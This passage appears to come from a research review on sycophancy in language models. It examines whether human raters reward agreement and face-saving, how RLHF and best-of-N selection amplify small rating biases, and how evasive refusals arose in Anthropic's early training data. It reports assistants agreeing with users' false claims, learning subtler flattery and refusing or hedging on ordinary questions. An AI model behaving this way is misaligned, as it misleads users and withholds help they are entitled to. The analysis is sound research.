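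The pattern of difficulty also suggests mistaken belief more than tact. The harder misconceptions were those that Claude 2 rated more likely to be true. The easiest group includes the claim that the Sandy Hook school shooting was a hoax, and the hardest includes the claim that the sun looks yellow from space, which is hardly an embarrassing mistake. If workers were trying to spare the user embarrassment, we might expect them to favour agreement at least as much on the easy misconceptions, unless they felt no wish to protect someone who denied a massacre. The agreeing answers were also arguments for a false claim, written without any instruction to comfort or praise the person who made it. The experiment therefore shows that raters can reward convincing errors, but it provides little evidence about face-saving.

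### Measuring face in the answers

Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, measured face-saving more directly. They divided it into four kinds of behaviour, using the idea of face that Goffman introduced and that Brown and Levinson split in two. Two kinds affirm the user:

- Validation reassures users about their feelings or point of view, as in "You're right to feel this way".
- Moral sycophancy takes the user's side in a conflict, whichever side that happens to be.

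The other two avoid challenging the user:

- Indirectness offers hedged or vague suggestions where clear guidance is possible.
- Framing accepts the assumptions in a question without examining them.

An answer to the coffee founder could do several of these at once by calling his excitement understandable (validation), remarking that some founders "might consider" reviewing their costs (indirectness), and explaining how to sell more cups, as though low sales were the problem (framing). Detecting moral sycophancy requires two prompts, one from each side of a quarrel, so the researchers left it out of their analysis of preference data.

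In the first version of the paper, from 2025, Cheng and colleagues collected 1,404 requests for personal advice from three datasets: 946 from PRISM, 359 from LMSYS-Chat-1M and 99 from UltraFeedback, whose ratings came from an AI judge. The preferred answers contained significantly more emotional validation and indirect language than the rejected ones. They did not differ in framing or "indirect action", which meant suggesting that users cope with or think about a problem when they could do something to change it.

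The 2026 version drops indirect action, raises the number of advice requests slightly to 1,445, and adds a fourth dataset of 10,000 random pairs from HH-RLHF. The pattern is the same in both samples.

| Behaviour | Advice requests: preferred answers | Advice requests: rejected answers | HH-RLHF: preferred answers | HH-RLHF: rejected answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | 38% | 33% | 5% | 4% |
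| Indirectness | 58% | 54% | 47% | 41% |
| Framing | 18% | 19% | 55% | 55% |

The differences in validation and indirectness are statistically significant but small. Framing showed no difference, and with 10,000 pairs even a two-point gap would probably have shown up. In the 2025 version, Cheng and colleagues noted that validation and indirect language concern how advice is expressed, whereas indirect action and framing concern its substance. Raters therefore seem to have rewarded gentle wording, but not answers that let a doubtful assumption stand. This is a much milder fault than the one hypothesized, since an honest assistant can also word its corrections gently.

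The gaps may also have causes unrelated to face. Cheng and colleagues compared average rates without holding other qualities of the answers constant. A longer answer has more room for both a sympathetic sentence and a hedge, so raters who preferred longer answers would produce gaps in the same direction. The sample from HH-RLHF may also include the harmlessness half of the dataset, where raters often had to choose between an evasive answer and a harmful one. Some hedges are justified, since an adviser who has read one paragraph about a marriage should not sound certain.

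### Telling warranted agreement from flattery

The fullest test so far comes from researchers at Meta. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, started from the point that agreement is often correct. A simple example shows why this matters. Suppose that raters care only about accuracy and pick the more accurate answer 70% of the time. Suppose also that 80% of users' claims are true, and that one answer in each pair agrees with the claim while the other disputes it. The agreeing answer then wins

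$$0.8 \times 0.7 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.62$$

or 62% of comparisons. Anyone who counted only agreement would conclude that these raters like flattery, although they choose the agreeing answer just 30% of the time when the user is wrong.

The researchers had a language model label both the claims and the answers. It labelled each claim as valid, partially valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, unverifiable, or a matter of religion or values. For example, "The Great Wall of China is visible from space" is invalid, "Remote work is more productive" is contested, and "My boss yelled at me today" is unverifiable. The model also scored how agreeable each answer was: strong challenge (0), soft challenge (1), clarifying question (2), neutral answer (3), omission (4), implicit validation (5) or explicit validation (6).

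The researchers applied this method to three datasets. In HH-RLHF, paid workers wrote the requests. Chatbot Arena is a public platform where people vote for one of two models' answers. Community Alignment, which its creators designed to study differences in values, has annotators from five countries choose among four answers. The researchers sampled up to 50,000 examples from each dataset and kept those in which the user made at least one claim. This left 41,783 graded instances, and splitting each four-way choice into pairs gave 32,891 comparisons for Community Alignment.

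Their main measure is a margin:

$$\text{margin} = P(\text{preferred answer more agreeable}) - P(\text{preferred answer less agreeable})$$

If raters ignored agreement and nothing else about the answers was related to it, the margin would be zero. The margin depends only on which of the two answers has the higher score, so a rater who prefers lavish praise to a blunt correction adds no more to it than one who prefers a neutral answer to a clarifying question.

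| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equal | Preferred answer less agreeable | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5% |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues call the preference for agreement positive but weak. In all three datasets, the most common result was a tie, where both answers were equally agreeable. Ties reduce the overall margin, but a reward model can learn nothing about agreement from them. Without ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% of the time in Community Alignment. If the answers differed only in agreement, a reward model would fit score differences of about 0.35 for HH-RLHF, 0.36 for Chatbot Arena and 0.10 for Community Alignment. The first two are not far below the 0.41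 in the invented coffee example.

The labels are noisy. When two other language models repeated the grading, any two graders agreed on which answer was more agreeable, or that they tied, for only 54% to 61% of pairs. The margins were more consistent across graders, ranging from +7.1% to +10.6% in HH-RLHF, from +8.6% to +10.2% in Chatbot Arena, and from +1.5% to +3.4% in Community Alignment. Random labelling errors tend to shrink such margins, so the true preference could be somewhat larger.

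### When the user is wrong

In a second analysis, Bhattacharjee and colleagues flagged answers that failed to challenge a claim that needed correcting. In HH-RLHF, only the preferred answer was flagged in 8.8% of pairs, and only the rejected answer in 6.4%. The corresponding figures were 10.9% and 8.8% in Chatbot Arena, and 6.6% and 6.5% in Community Alignment. So when just one answer was flagged, HH-RLHF raters preferred it about 58% of the time and Arena voters about 55%, while Community Alignment annotators had almost no preference. These pairs are the study's closest match to mixed pairs.

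People also disliked the opposite mistake, challenging a valid claim. In 6.3% of Chatbot Arena pairs, the rejected answer did this and the preferred answer didn't, while the reverse happened in 2.2%. This preference is much stronger, and it is reasonable because false corrections are unhelpful. It may still have a bad effect on training, because a reward model that can't tell whether a user is right could learn to give lower scores to answers that challenge users, even when the users are wrong.

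The margins also vary a great deal with the kind of claim.

| Claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, about facts | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Valid, about the user's actions or work | +15.1% | +11.5% | +3.1% |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7% | +19.6% | +3.3% |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |

In the first two rows, raters rewarded agreement when it was right to agree. This accounts for much of the overall preference for agreement in HH-RLHF, where the margin drops to +3.4% for invalid claims about morals or relationships. Someone might insist, for example, that reading a partner's messages is a normal part of a loving relationship. The largest margin in the table was for the same kind of claim in Chatbot Arena, where voters tended to favour the answer that agreed. Community Alignment annotators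 leaned very slightly towards the one that did not.

The researchers reported any group with more than 100 comparisons, so some of these groups may be small. In a group of the minimum size, with about half the pairs tied, chance alone could move the margin by about 14 points either way. Chatbot Arena's +23.4% would still be clearly above zero, but chance could explain the margins in the other two datasets. A message counted as invalid if any one of its claims was, so these groups include people who were partly right.

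### What a wish to save face would predict

If raters want to spare users embarrassment, they should favour agreement most when the user seems likely to take criticism badly. Bhattacharjee and colleagues labelled a user's openness to disagreement as low if the user wanted validation, sounded defensive or treated the matter as settled, and as high if the user invited criticism or seemed reflective. Overall, the preference for agreeable answers was stronger when openness was low.

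| Claim and dataset | Margin when openness was low | Margin when openness was high |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, HH-RLHF | +19.3% | +13.9% |
| Valid, Chatbot Arena | +21.8% | +13.4% |
| Valid, Community Alignment | +8.6% | +3.2% |
| Unverifiable, HH-RLHF | +5.6% | +8.4% |
| Unverifiable, Chatbot Arena | +17.2% | +5.3% |
| Unverifiable, Community Alignment | −1.4% | −0.9% |

The rows for valid claims are the best evidence in the study that raters respond to how a user might feel. Agreeing with a valid claim is accurate whatever the user's attitude, yet the preference for agreement was five to eight points higher when users did not want to hear disagreement. For unverifiable claims, such as one person's account of a quarrel, the user's openness to disagreement made a large difference only in Chatbot Arena. Arena voters also slightly preferred the less agreeable answer (−3.5%) when a user with an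 invalid claim had invited criticism, as we would expect if they were reacting to the user's attitude.

A rater may reward reassurance because the user signalled a wish for it. In Chatbot Arena, the voter and the user are the same person, so someone who did not want criticism may simply have voted against it. Such a vote could protect the voter's own face, whether or not they realised it.

If raters favour agreement out of considered kindness rather than face-saving, they should favour it less when a mistake could harm the user's finances or health. The margin in favour of agreement did fall in HH-RLHF, from +12.5% at low stakes to +2.9% at high stakes, but in Chatbot Arena it rose from +7.8% to +16.3%. Kindness is a poor explanation for that rise. Voters may have wanted to avoid unwelcome news about something important, but the topics probably also differed between low and high stakes, and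 the share of users who were right may have differed too.

Community Alignment is the hardest dataset to reconcile with the hypothesis. Users' beliefs about themselves came up in 37.0% of its conversations, compared with 13.3% in HH-RLHF and 9.8% in Chatbot Arena, and it also had the largest share of moral and interpersonal claims. It therefore contained the most material that could embarrass someone, yet it showed the weakest preference for agreement. When users held unsupported beliefs about themselves, its annotators preferred the less agreeable answer by a margin of 7.7%. Argyris thought nearly everyone follows the same defensive rule under threat. If comparing answers were threatening enough to trigger that rule, its effects should appear in all three groups of raters.

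It is unclear why Community Alignment differs. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that Arena voters may pick a personal favourite, while Community Alignment annotators may think more explicitly about values. If so, a company could weaken the bias by changing the task, which would be surprising if the cause were a habit that raters aren't aware of. But the datasets also differ in their prompts, the models that wrote the answers and the raters' countries.

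Language doesn't seem to be the explanation, since the margin was still only +0.7% in the English part of Community Alignment. Nationality might matter more. Among annotators in the United States, the margin was +10.1% on invalid factual claims and +3.4% on valid ones, the reverse of what we would expect if they favoured accuracy. But the +10.1% is based on 375 comparisons from about 125 choices, so it could be due to chance. The same annotators had a margin of −14.2% on contested beliefs that users held about themselves, from an even smaller sample.

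Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that their results weaken the simple account that annotators generally prefer agreement and so teach models to flatter. That seems right for Community Alignment, and the results also seem to weaken the idea that all raters share one bias. The account still holds in a weaker form for the other two datasets, where raters modestly favoured answers that wrongly agreed with the user. In Chatbot Arena, the preference for agreement was strong on some of the subjects where people most dislike being wrong.

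### From labels to behaviour

None of these studies trained one assistant on the choices that favour agreement and another on the rest, so they don't show how much an assistant would learn from those that favour agreement. The labels may not be the main source of sycophancy. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, found that three openly documented models were about as sycophantic before preference training as after it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found pressure towards agreement in the rubrics of AI judges and in stored profiles of users.

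Counting agreement in the labels can also miss part of what a model learns from them. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes experiments in which one "teacher" model wrote the preferred answers and another wrote the rejected ones. An AI judge found agreement in 5.93% of the preferred answers and 6.41% of the rejected ones. When only one answer endorsed a user's false premise, it was the preferred answer 10.6% of the time. By the measures researchers have applied to human ratings, this dataset should discourage flattery, yet models trained on such pairs still learned sycophantic agreement. The pairs did not come from human raters, so the result is not evidence about raters' motives. But it does mean that a margin near zero, like the one in Community Alignment, does not guarantee that an assistant trained on the data will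 disagree with users when they are wrong.

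## How a small bias in ratings grows during training

In the preference datasets, raters favoured agreement only slightly. Chatbot Arena voters, for example, chose the answer that wrongly left a claim unchallenged about 55% of the time. An assistant that copied those voters would agree with a false claim slightly more than half the time, but training it to maximise reward can push the rate much higher.

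In a 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning paper, Shapira and colleagues worked out when a small bias in ratings grows during training. They followed the bias from the ratings to the reward model, and then from the reward model to the assistant.

### From ratings to reward

Take a single prompt that contains a false belief, such as the coffee founder's claim that selling more cups will make his company profitable. Some possible answers agree with the claim and others correct it. The reward tilt is the average score of the first group minus the average score of the second:

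$$\text{tilt} = \mathbb{E}[\,r(y) \mid y \text{ agrees}\,] - \mathbb{E}[\,r(y) \mid y \text{ corrects}\,]$$

Each answer counts in proportion to how often the base model (the assistant before this stage of training) would write it. A positive tilt means agreeing with the false belief earns more reward on average than correcting it.

In the theory, only mixed pairs can create this tilt. When a rater compares two agreeing answers, her choice shows which kind of agreement she likes better, but not whether she would rather have read a correction. The same is true of two corrections. Shapira and colleagues therefore summarise the raters' bias with a statistic that covers mixed pairs alone:

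$$B = \mathbb{E}_{\text{mixed pairs}}\left[\ln\frac{P(\text{agreeing answer wins})}{1 - P(\text{agreeing answer wins})}\right]$$

The expression in brackets is the log-odds that raters prefer agreement, which is also the score difference at which the Bradley–Terry formula reproduces their split. If raters choose agreement 55% of the time in every mixed pair, B is ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. If some set of scores can reproduce all the raters' preferences on this prompt, the fitted score difference in each mixed pair equals the log-odds for that pair. The averages are then equal too, so the tilt is exactly B.

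Sometimes no set of scores can match all the raters' preferences, because the preferences are circular. Shapira and colleagues construct an example with two answers that agree with the user, a and b, and two that correct the user, c and d. Raters prefer b to d 98% of the time, d to c 94% of the time, and c to b 64% of the time. The measure B favours agreement by 0.32, yet the best-fitting scores favour correction by about 0.07.

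The example is contrived, but raters who form their preferences on the spot could produce milder circles. Shapira and colleagues prove that the tilt stays positive if B is large enough relative to the average error of the fitted probabilities on mixed pairs. For instance, if all the probabilities lie between 20% and 80%, a B of 0.20 guarantees a positive tilt when that error is below about 3 percentage points.

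The theory also assumes that the reward model can give each answer any score, independently of the others, but a real reward model has to generalise from features that many answers share. If raters prefer the warmer of two agreeing answers, and agreeing answers are usually warmer than corrections, the reward model could learn to score agreement higher without being trained on any comparison between an agreeing answer and a correction. The small preference for validating language that Cheng and colleagues found in the datasets might contribute to a bias towards agreement in this way.

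### Why more ratings do not help

Collecting more ratings removes some errors but not a shared bias. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, write the preference that a reward model learns as an average over the states that raters may be in while they work:

$$\bar{p} = \mathbb{E}_s[\,p_s\,]$$

Here $p_s$ is the probability that a rater in state $s$ prefers a given answer. If the states push choices in different directions around a stable preference, their effects cancel as the dataset grows. But if one state is common and always pushes choices the same way, it shifts the average, and more data doesn't correct the shift.

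Suppose raters choose between a response that agrees with the user and one that corrects the user. In half of the comparisons they feel at ease and choose each equally often. In the other half they feel uncomfortable and choose the agreeing response 60% of the time. Overall, they choose it 55% of the time, whether they judge a thousand pairs or a million. With 10,000 pairs, chance typically moves the observed rate by only about half a percentage point, and a larger dataset measures the bias even more precisely.

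Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk write about raters under sustained strain, such as people who also label distressing material. They offer a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, but no data. But their argument about quality control applies to face-saving too. Raters who share a bias agree with one another, so a company that checks its raters by measuring their agreement will not detect the bias, and might even drop the few raters who are frank.

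### From reward to behaviour

Shapira and colleagues describe the second stage as a trade-off between a high average reward and a penalty for moving away from the base model. The policy that makes the best of this trade-off has a simple form:

$$\pi_\beta(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y)\, e^{\beta r(y)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\big[e^{\beta r(y)}\big]$$

The trained policy's probability for each answer is the base model's probability multiplied by a weight that grows with the reward, then divided by Z so that the probabilities sum to one. A larger β means stronger optimisation. Many papers instead use β for the strength of the penalty. The penalty weight, written λ in Bai and colleagues' formula, corresponds to 1/β here.

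Suppose the base model agrees with the founder's false claim 30% of the time, the tilt is 0.20, and the reward depends only on agreement. The odds of agreement start at 3 to 7, and each unit of β multiplies them by about 1.22, the raters' own odds of choosing agreement (55/45). At β = 1, the agreement rate rises to 34%. At β = 5, training has in effect applied the raters' slight preference five times, and the rate is 54%. At β = 10, it is 76%, well above the 55% rate at which the raters themselves chose agreement.

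The table compares this case with two others. In one, raters choose the answer that agrees 58% of the time, about as often as HH-RLHF raters did when only one answer wrongly left a claim unchallenged. In the other, the base model agrees with the false claim only 1% of the time.

| Optimisation | Base model agrees 30%, raters 55% | Base model agrees 30%, raters 58% | Base model agrees 1%, raters 55% |
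|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 34% | 37% | 1.2% |
| β = 5 | 54% | 68% | 2.7% |
| β = 10 | 76% | 92% | 7.0% |
| Best of four samples | 76% | 76% | 3.9% |

Real rewards depend on much more than agreement. For the general case, Shapira and colleagues prove an exact result. Let A be 1 for an agreeing answer and 0 for a correction. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[A] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[A] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{base}}\big(A,\, e^{\beta r}\big)}{Z}$$

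Training makes agreement more common exactly when, among the answers the base model would write, agreeing answers tend to have larger weights than corrections. When optimisation is weak, the change is approximately β times the covariance between agreement and the reward itself. This equals βp(1 − p) times the tilt, where p is the base model's agreement rate. In the example at β = 1, the approximate rise is 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.20, or 4.2 percentage points, and the exact rise is 4.4.

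Rewarding other qualities of the answers does not necessarily weaken the effect. Suppose clarity also adds to the reward, and agreeing answers are just as likely to be clear as corrections. Clarity then raises the average weight of both groups by the same factor. The factor cancels, so the rates for β in the table stay the same.

A penalty as weak as Bai and colleagues' would barely restrain this growth. A policy that always agreed with the founder, but otherwise wrote the same agreeing answers as before, would diverge by only ln(1/0.3), or about 1.2. Its penalty would be 0.0012, while its reward would rise by 0.14. Their λ corresponds to a β of 1,000, at which the formula predicts agreement practically every time, though real training only approximates the formula's optimum.

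### Picking the best of several answers

A developer can also use a reward model without changing the policy, by sampling several answers and keeping the one with the highest score. In the example, the best of four samples is an agreeing answer unless all four are corrections. The chance of four corrections is 0.7⁴, or 24%, so the method selects agreement 76% of the time. Selection uses only the ranking of the answers, so scoring agreement 0.01 higher has the same effect as scoring it 2 higher.

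This holds only because the example has just two possible scores. Shapira and colleagues' general formula replaces the reward with each answer's rank:

$$\text{change in agreement rate} = N\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{base}}\big(A,\, U^{N-1}\big)$$

N is the number of samples, and U is the share of the base model's answers that score no higher than a given answer. The formula assumes no two answers have the same score. As N grows, only answers near the top of the ranking keep much weight, so the outcome depends on whether the best-scoring answers agree with the user or correct them.

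A small tilt has a large effect on this kind of selection only when little else separates the answers. If other qualities spread the scores within each group in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a tilt of 0.20 raises agreement from 30% to only about 34% with four samples, and to about 40% with 64.

### When agreement does not grow

Training has little agreement to amplify if the base model already gives the right answer almost every time. The last column of the table shows a model that starts out agreeing with the false claim only 1% of the time. Even at β = 10, it agrees 7% of the time, compared with 76% for the model that started at 30%. But in the two-score example, choosing the best of 64 samples would still raise the rate from 1% to 47%.

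Training will have few agreeing answers to reinforce only if the base model reliably gives the correct answer even after the user has stated a false belief. A model may correctly multiply 17 by 6 when asked neutrally but often agree when the user suggests 112, and training can then reinforce those agreeing answers.

This condition may help explain why Anthropic found more sycophancy in conversations about relationships and spirituality. A base model is likely to be less sure of its answers on those subjects than on arithmetic, so a slight bias among raters could grow more there, even if the bias started out the same for every subject.

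Agreement may also fail to grow if raters occasionally dislike it intensely. The statistic B averages log-odds, not percentages, so a few crushing defeats can outweigh many narrow wins. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers are tasteful and beat corrections 60% of the time, while the tenth fawns so crudely that it wins only 2% of the time. Agreement still wins 54% of all mixed pairs. But the average log-odds are

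$$0.9 \times 0.405 + 0.1 \times (-3.892) \approx -0.02$$

so the tilt is slightly negative, and very weak optimisation would make agreement slightly rarer.

Stronger optimisation undoes this because training can remove the crude flattery and keep the subtle kind, which still scores higher than correction. If the base model agrees 30% of the time and all corrections score the same, agreement starts to increase once β passes about 0.03. It reaches 37% at β = 1 and 75% at β = 5. An assistant may therefore learn to flatter more subtly because raters dislike obvious flattery.

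Shapira and colleagues also describe the opposite case, in which a few corrections score extremely well. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, most corrections score 0, and one correction in twenty scores 3, perhaps because it explains the loss on each cup and shows the founder how to fix it. From a base rate of 30%, agreement first rises to about 39%, near β = 0.75. It then falls to 30% at about β = 1.36 and 13% at β = 2, as the high-scoring corrections become more common. So the average tilt predicts the direction of change only for weak optimisation. Under stronger optimisation, the result depends heavily on the best answers of each kind, and an assistant that sometimes writes outstanding corrections could become more honest even though raters usually prefer agreement.

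### Measuring the tilt in reward models

To find out how common positive tilt is, Shapira and colleagues used trivia questions and common misconceptions from an earlier test by Sharma and colleagues. In some prompts, the user tentatively suggests an answer. One user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and adds, "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure". In other prompts, the user challenges the assistant's first answer and asks whether it is sure.

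For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing answers by instructing a model to support the user's position without admitting that it could be wrong. They generated 64 corrections by instructing the model to put factual accuracy first. They then scored all 128 answers with public reward models of about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, which other developers had trained on human comparisons.

The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. This share was slightly higher when the user challenged the assistant than when the user suggested an answer. It was similar across the reward models, including the larger ones.

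The reward therefore favoured correction on most prompts. A reward model that scored answers at random would show a positive tilt about half the time, so these models did detect or reward accuracy to some extent. Where they failed, a plausible cause is missing knowledge. A small reward model may not have learned whether muscle turns into fat, a problem the theory excludes by assuming unlimited data and capacity. Shapira and colleagues did not examine the ratings used to train these reward models, so they could not show that raters had caused the tilt.

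Style may have contributed as well. The instruction to support the user probably produced more encouraging answers, and Shapira and colleagues did not control for length or strength of sentiment. Some prompts also had no false belief to correct, such as one in which the user asks for the assistant's favourite colour and suggests blue.

The researchers then tested whether the tilt predicts behaviour. They sorted the prompts by whether the tilt was positive or negative, sampled answers from a different model, and used the same reward model to select the best one. As the number of samples grew, the share of selected answers that agreed with the user rose on prompts with positive tilt and fell on prompts with negative tilt.

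This is partly true by construction, since the same reward model sorted the prompts and selected the answers. But the result could have been different, because the answers used to measure the tilt came from special instructions to agree or correct, while the answers used for selection did not. A few outliers among the top-scoring answers could also have reversed the direction. The average tilt was a useful guide despite both complications.

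Shapira and colleagues also compared a public model before and after reinforcement learning and found it more sycophantic afterwards. This training is closer to how companies train assistants, but the researchers did not train the model against the reward models they had measured. The increase in sycophancy is consistent with the theory, though something else in the training could have caused it.

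These tests mostly concern trivia, and a user who is "really not sure" about muscle and fat would lose little face if corrected. The tests show that reward models often favour agreement with errors, but not that they favour it more when a correction would embarrass someone.

### What reward models learn from the datasets

Another study, *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026), gives reason to doubt that reward models always pick up a mild preference for agreement. The researchers trained the same model on 25 random subsets of each of two datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment. Each pair of answers was in 20 subsets and missing from five, so they could compare how well the models predicted a rater's choice with and without having seen it in training. They then looked for which of 84 features of the answers, including politeness, emotion, complexity and three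 measures of sycophancy, explained the results.

Length and compliance explained more than the sycophancy measures, which together explained very little. On unfamiliar pairs, the reward models gave higher scores to longer answers and to answers that did what the user had asked, even where raters had preferred a brief reply or a refusal. The models could learn such exceptions only by memorising them.

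Accepting the user's framing without question was an exception of this kind. When only the preferred answer accepted the framing, reward models not trained on the pair were markedly worse at predicting the rater's choice. Some raters had rewarded such answers, but the reward models did not learn a general rule from those choices.

This is evidence against a simple transfer from ratings to reward, though only for these datasets. Community Alignment showed almost no preference for agreement in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' analysis, so the reward models had little such preference to learn from it. Verhoeven and colleagues did not test HH-RLHF or Chatbot Arena, where the preference was stronger. Rewarding compliance could also favour agreement indirectly. The founder asked for a launch plan, which the agreeing answer supplies, while the correction advises him to renegotiate the courier's fee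 first.

### Swapping labels at random

Wu measured how much damage bad ratings do by swapping the preferred and rejected answers in a random share of HH-RLHF's 160,800 training pairs. Wu then trained reward models on the altered data and tested them on pairs with their original labels.

Swapping 16.3% of the labels halved the average score difference between preferred and rejected answers for a reward model with 86 million parameters. For one with 2 billion, the same drop required swapping 32.6%. Companies usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of test pairs in which it gives the preferred answer the higher score. Accuracy barely changed, falling in the smaller model by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped and by 4.5 points with 30%. It fell to chance only when half the labels were swapped.

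The Bradley–Terry formula suggests why. Random swaps move each split in raters' preferences towards 50/50 without reversing it. If 75% of raters prefer one answer, swapping a quarter of the labels reduces its share to 62.5%. The best-fitting score difference falls from 1.10 to 0.51, but the same answer still scores higher, so accuracy can stay the same.

A consistent bias can turn an even split into a preference for agreement by changing very few labels, which random swaps could never do. Suppose one pair in ten is mixed, and unbiased raters would split these pairs evenly. Moving the split to 55% in favour of agreement requires changing only 5% of the mixed pairs, or one label in 200 across the whole dataset.

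The reward model's accuracy on test pairs is very unlikely to reveal a change that small. The test pairs also usually come from the same raters as the training pairs. If the raters share the bias, a reward model that has learned it will predict their choices slightly better than an unbiased one, and the company will count the bias as an improvement.

Wu also compared errors on clear and close choices. Swapping the 30% of pairs with the largest score differences left the reward signal largely intact, while swapping the 30% with the smallest differences nearly destroyed it. The smaller model reversed its preference on 23% of test pairs after the clear choices were swapped and on 40% after the close ones were. Close choices matter for face-saving because slight discomfort is most likely to tip a rater's choice when the two answers seem about equally good. But Wu's swaps did not favour agreement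 or any other quality, so they don't show how sycophantic a reward model would become.

In a final test, Wu generated 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, let the damaged reward models choose the best, and graded the choices with the undamaged model. When half the labels were wrong, choosing from more answers was no better than picking one at random. Yet the damaged model's scores kept rising as the number of answers grew, so a developer who watched only those scores would have thought selection was working.

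Wu did not train a policy against the damaged models. The grader learned from the original HH-RLHF ratings, so if those raters shared a preference for flattery, it would score flattery as quality.

### A bias with no stated cause

Shapira and colleagues' theory takes the raters' preference for agreement as given. Its prediction is the same whether raters are protecting the founder's feelings, share his mistake about volume and profit, or openly believe that he needs encouragement. The remedy they derive, a penalty on agreement, also works the same way in each case. Their conjecture about author-coupled rating is separate from the mathematics.

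The theory therefore supports one part of the hypothesis, that training can pass on and enlarge a bias in ratings. It also shows that even preferences as weak as those in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena can matter. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a more general mathematical framework for measuring which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more common. This might help to separate the effect of reward tilt from other causes of sycophancy.

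Researchers could also look for signs of face-saving in a reward model by presenting the coffee plan as a textbook exercise in one prompt and as the user's cherished project in another, then comparing the tilts for the same set of answers. A larger tilt for the cherished project would suggest that the reward model had learned to favour agreement when a correction might hurt, though it could have learned this from raters who were being deliberately kind rather than saving face.

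## Evasive hedging and admissions of error

An assistant can keep an awkward truth from someone without agreeing to anything false, by being vague or declining to answer. If raters want to spare people embarrassment, they will probably reward such answers as well as flattery. But people use "hedging" for at least four kinds of answer, one of which is desirable. The table shows how each might sound if the coffee founder asked whether his plan would work.

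| Kind of hedging | Example | Whose face it could protect |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated uncertainty | "You lose two dollars on every cup. I don't know whether a courier could carry several at once, which would change that." | Nobody's |
| Indirect criticism | "Some founders find it useful to revisit their delivery costs." | The founder's |
| False balance | "Some would say that volume will fix this, and others would disagree." | The founder's, and that of anyone who would have to defend a verdict |
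| Declining to engage | "I can't judge business plans. An accountant may be able to help." | The founder's, and that of anyone who would have to defend a verdict |

The face-saving account predicts that raters will reward indirect criticism, false balance and refusals. It gives little basis for predicting how they will rate calibrated uncertainty, which neither helps nor harms the founder's image. A rater protecting the company's image, though, might mark it down.

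The prediction about indirect criticism has some support, since preferred answers in public datasets contained slightly more indirect language than rejected ones. There is very little evidence on false balance. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that in political contexts assistants often use weasel words, which are vague qualifiers that commit the speaker to nothing. But raters may have had nothing to do with this, since a company might want noncommittal answers about politics for its own reasons.

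### Why evasive answers won in Anthropic's data

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) reports that Anthropic's earlier assistant often refused to answer controversial questions, and that after one objectionable request it could keep giving evasive replies for the rest of the conversation. They say this happened because crowdworkers had rewarded evasive responses to harmful requests.

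That supports the hypothesis less directly than it seems to, because in the harmlessness half of the data the workers marked the more harmful response instead of choosing the one they liked better.

Suppose a worker asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi. One response recommends an app for the job, and the other just says "I can't answer that". The worker marks the first as more harmful, so the refusal wins, even if she finds it useless and irritating. Now suppose the refusal is paired with a response explaining that breaking in would invade the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal. Neither response is harmful, so she has little basis for choosing. If she reports only the weakest preference, the researchers discard the pair. Data collected this way will include many comparisons in which a refusal beats harmful help, but little information on whether a good explanation beats a refusal.

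The conversation then continued from the response the worker had marked as more harmful. Bai and colleagues had hoped for an assistant that behaves like a "hostage negotiator", explaining what is wrong with a request and perhaps talking the person out of it. They concluded that their models never learned how to reply this way after the first turn, because the data covered only what to avoid. Training on a larger share of ordinary requests for help partly fixed the problem.

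In the other half of the data, where Anthropic asked which response was more helpful, workers rewarded engagement, which suggests that they did not like evasion for its own sake. A reward model trained mainly on helpfulness did much worse than chance at predicting the harmlessness choices. It usually gave a higher score to the response that workers had marked as more harmful.

Face-saving could still have influenced workers' choices between a refusal and an explanation, because an explanation tells the person that the request was wrong. But the workers were paid to try to cause trouble with their requests, so a rebuke was unlikely to embarrass them. Anthropic later told workers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless responses, a preference they could not express in the original task.

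### The penalty on doubt

If raters liked every kind of hedging, they would also like answers that express doubt. The evidence suggests that they slightly dislike them.

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, searched four preference datasets, including Anthropic's, for "weakeners" such as "I'm not sure, maybe" and "strengtheners" such as "I'm 100% certain". Weakeners appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of preferred ones, and strengtheners appeared in 2.95% and 2.72%. So raters preferred plain statements to either, and strengtheners to weakeners.

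Some of this may be a preference for accuracy. When Zhou and colleagues put exam questions to nine language models, answers containing strengtheners were right 53% of the time, compared with 32% for those containing weakeners. If the answers in the preference datasets followed a similar pattern, raters who cared only about accuracy would still reject hedged answers more often than confident ones.

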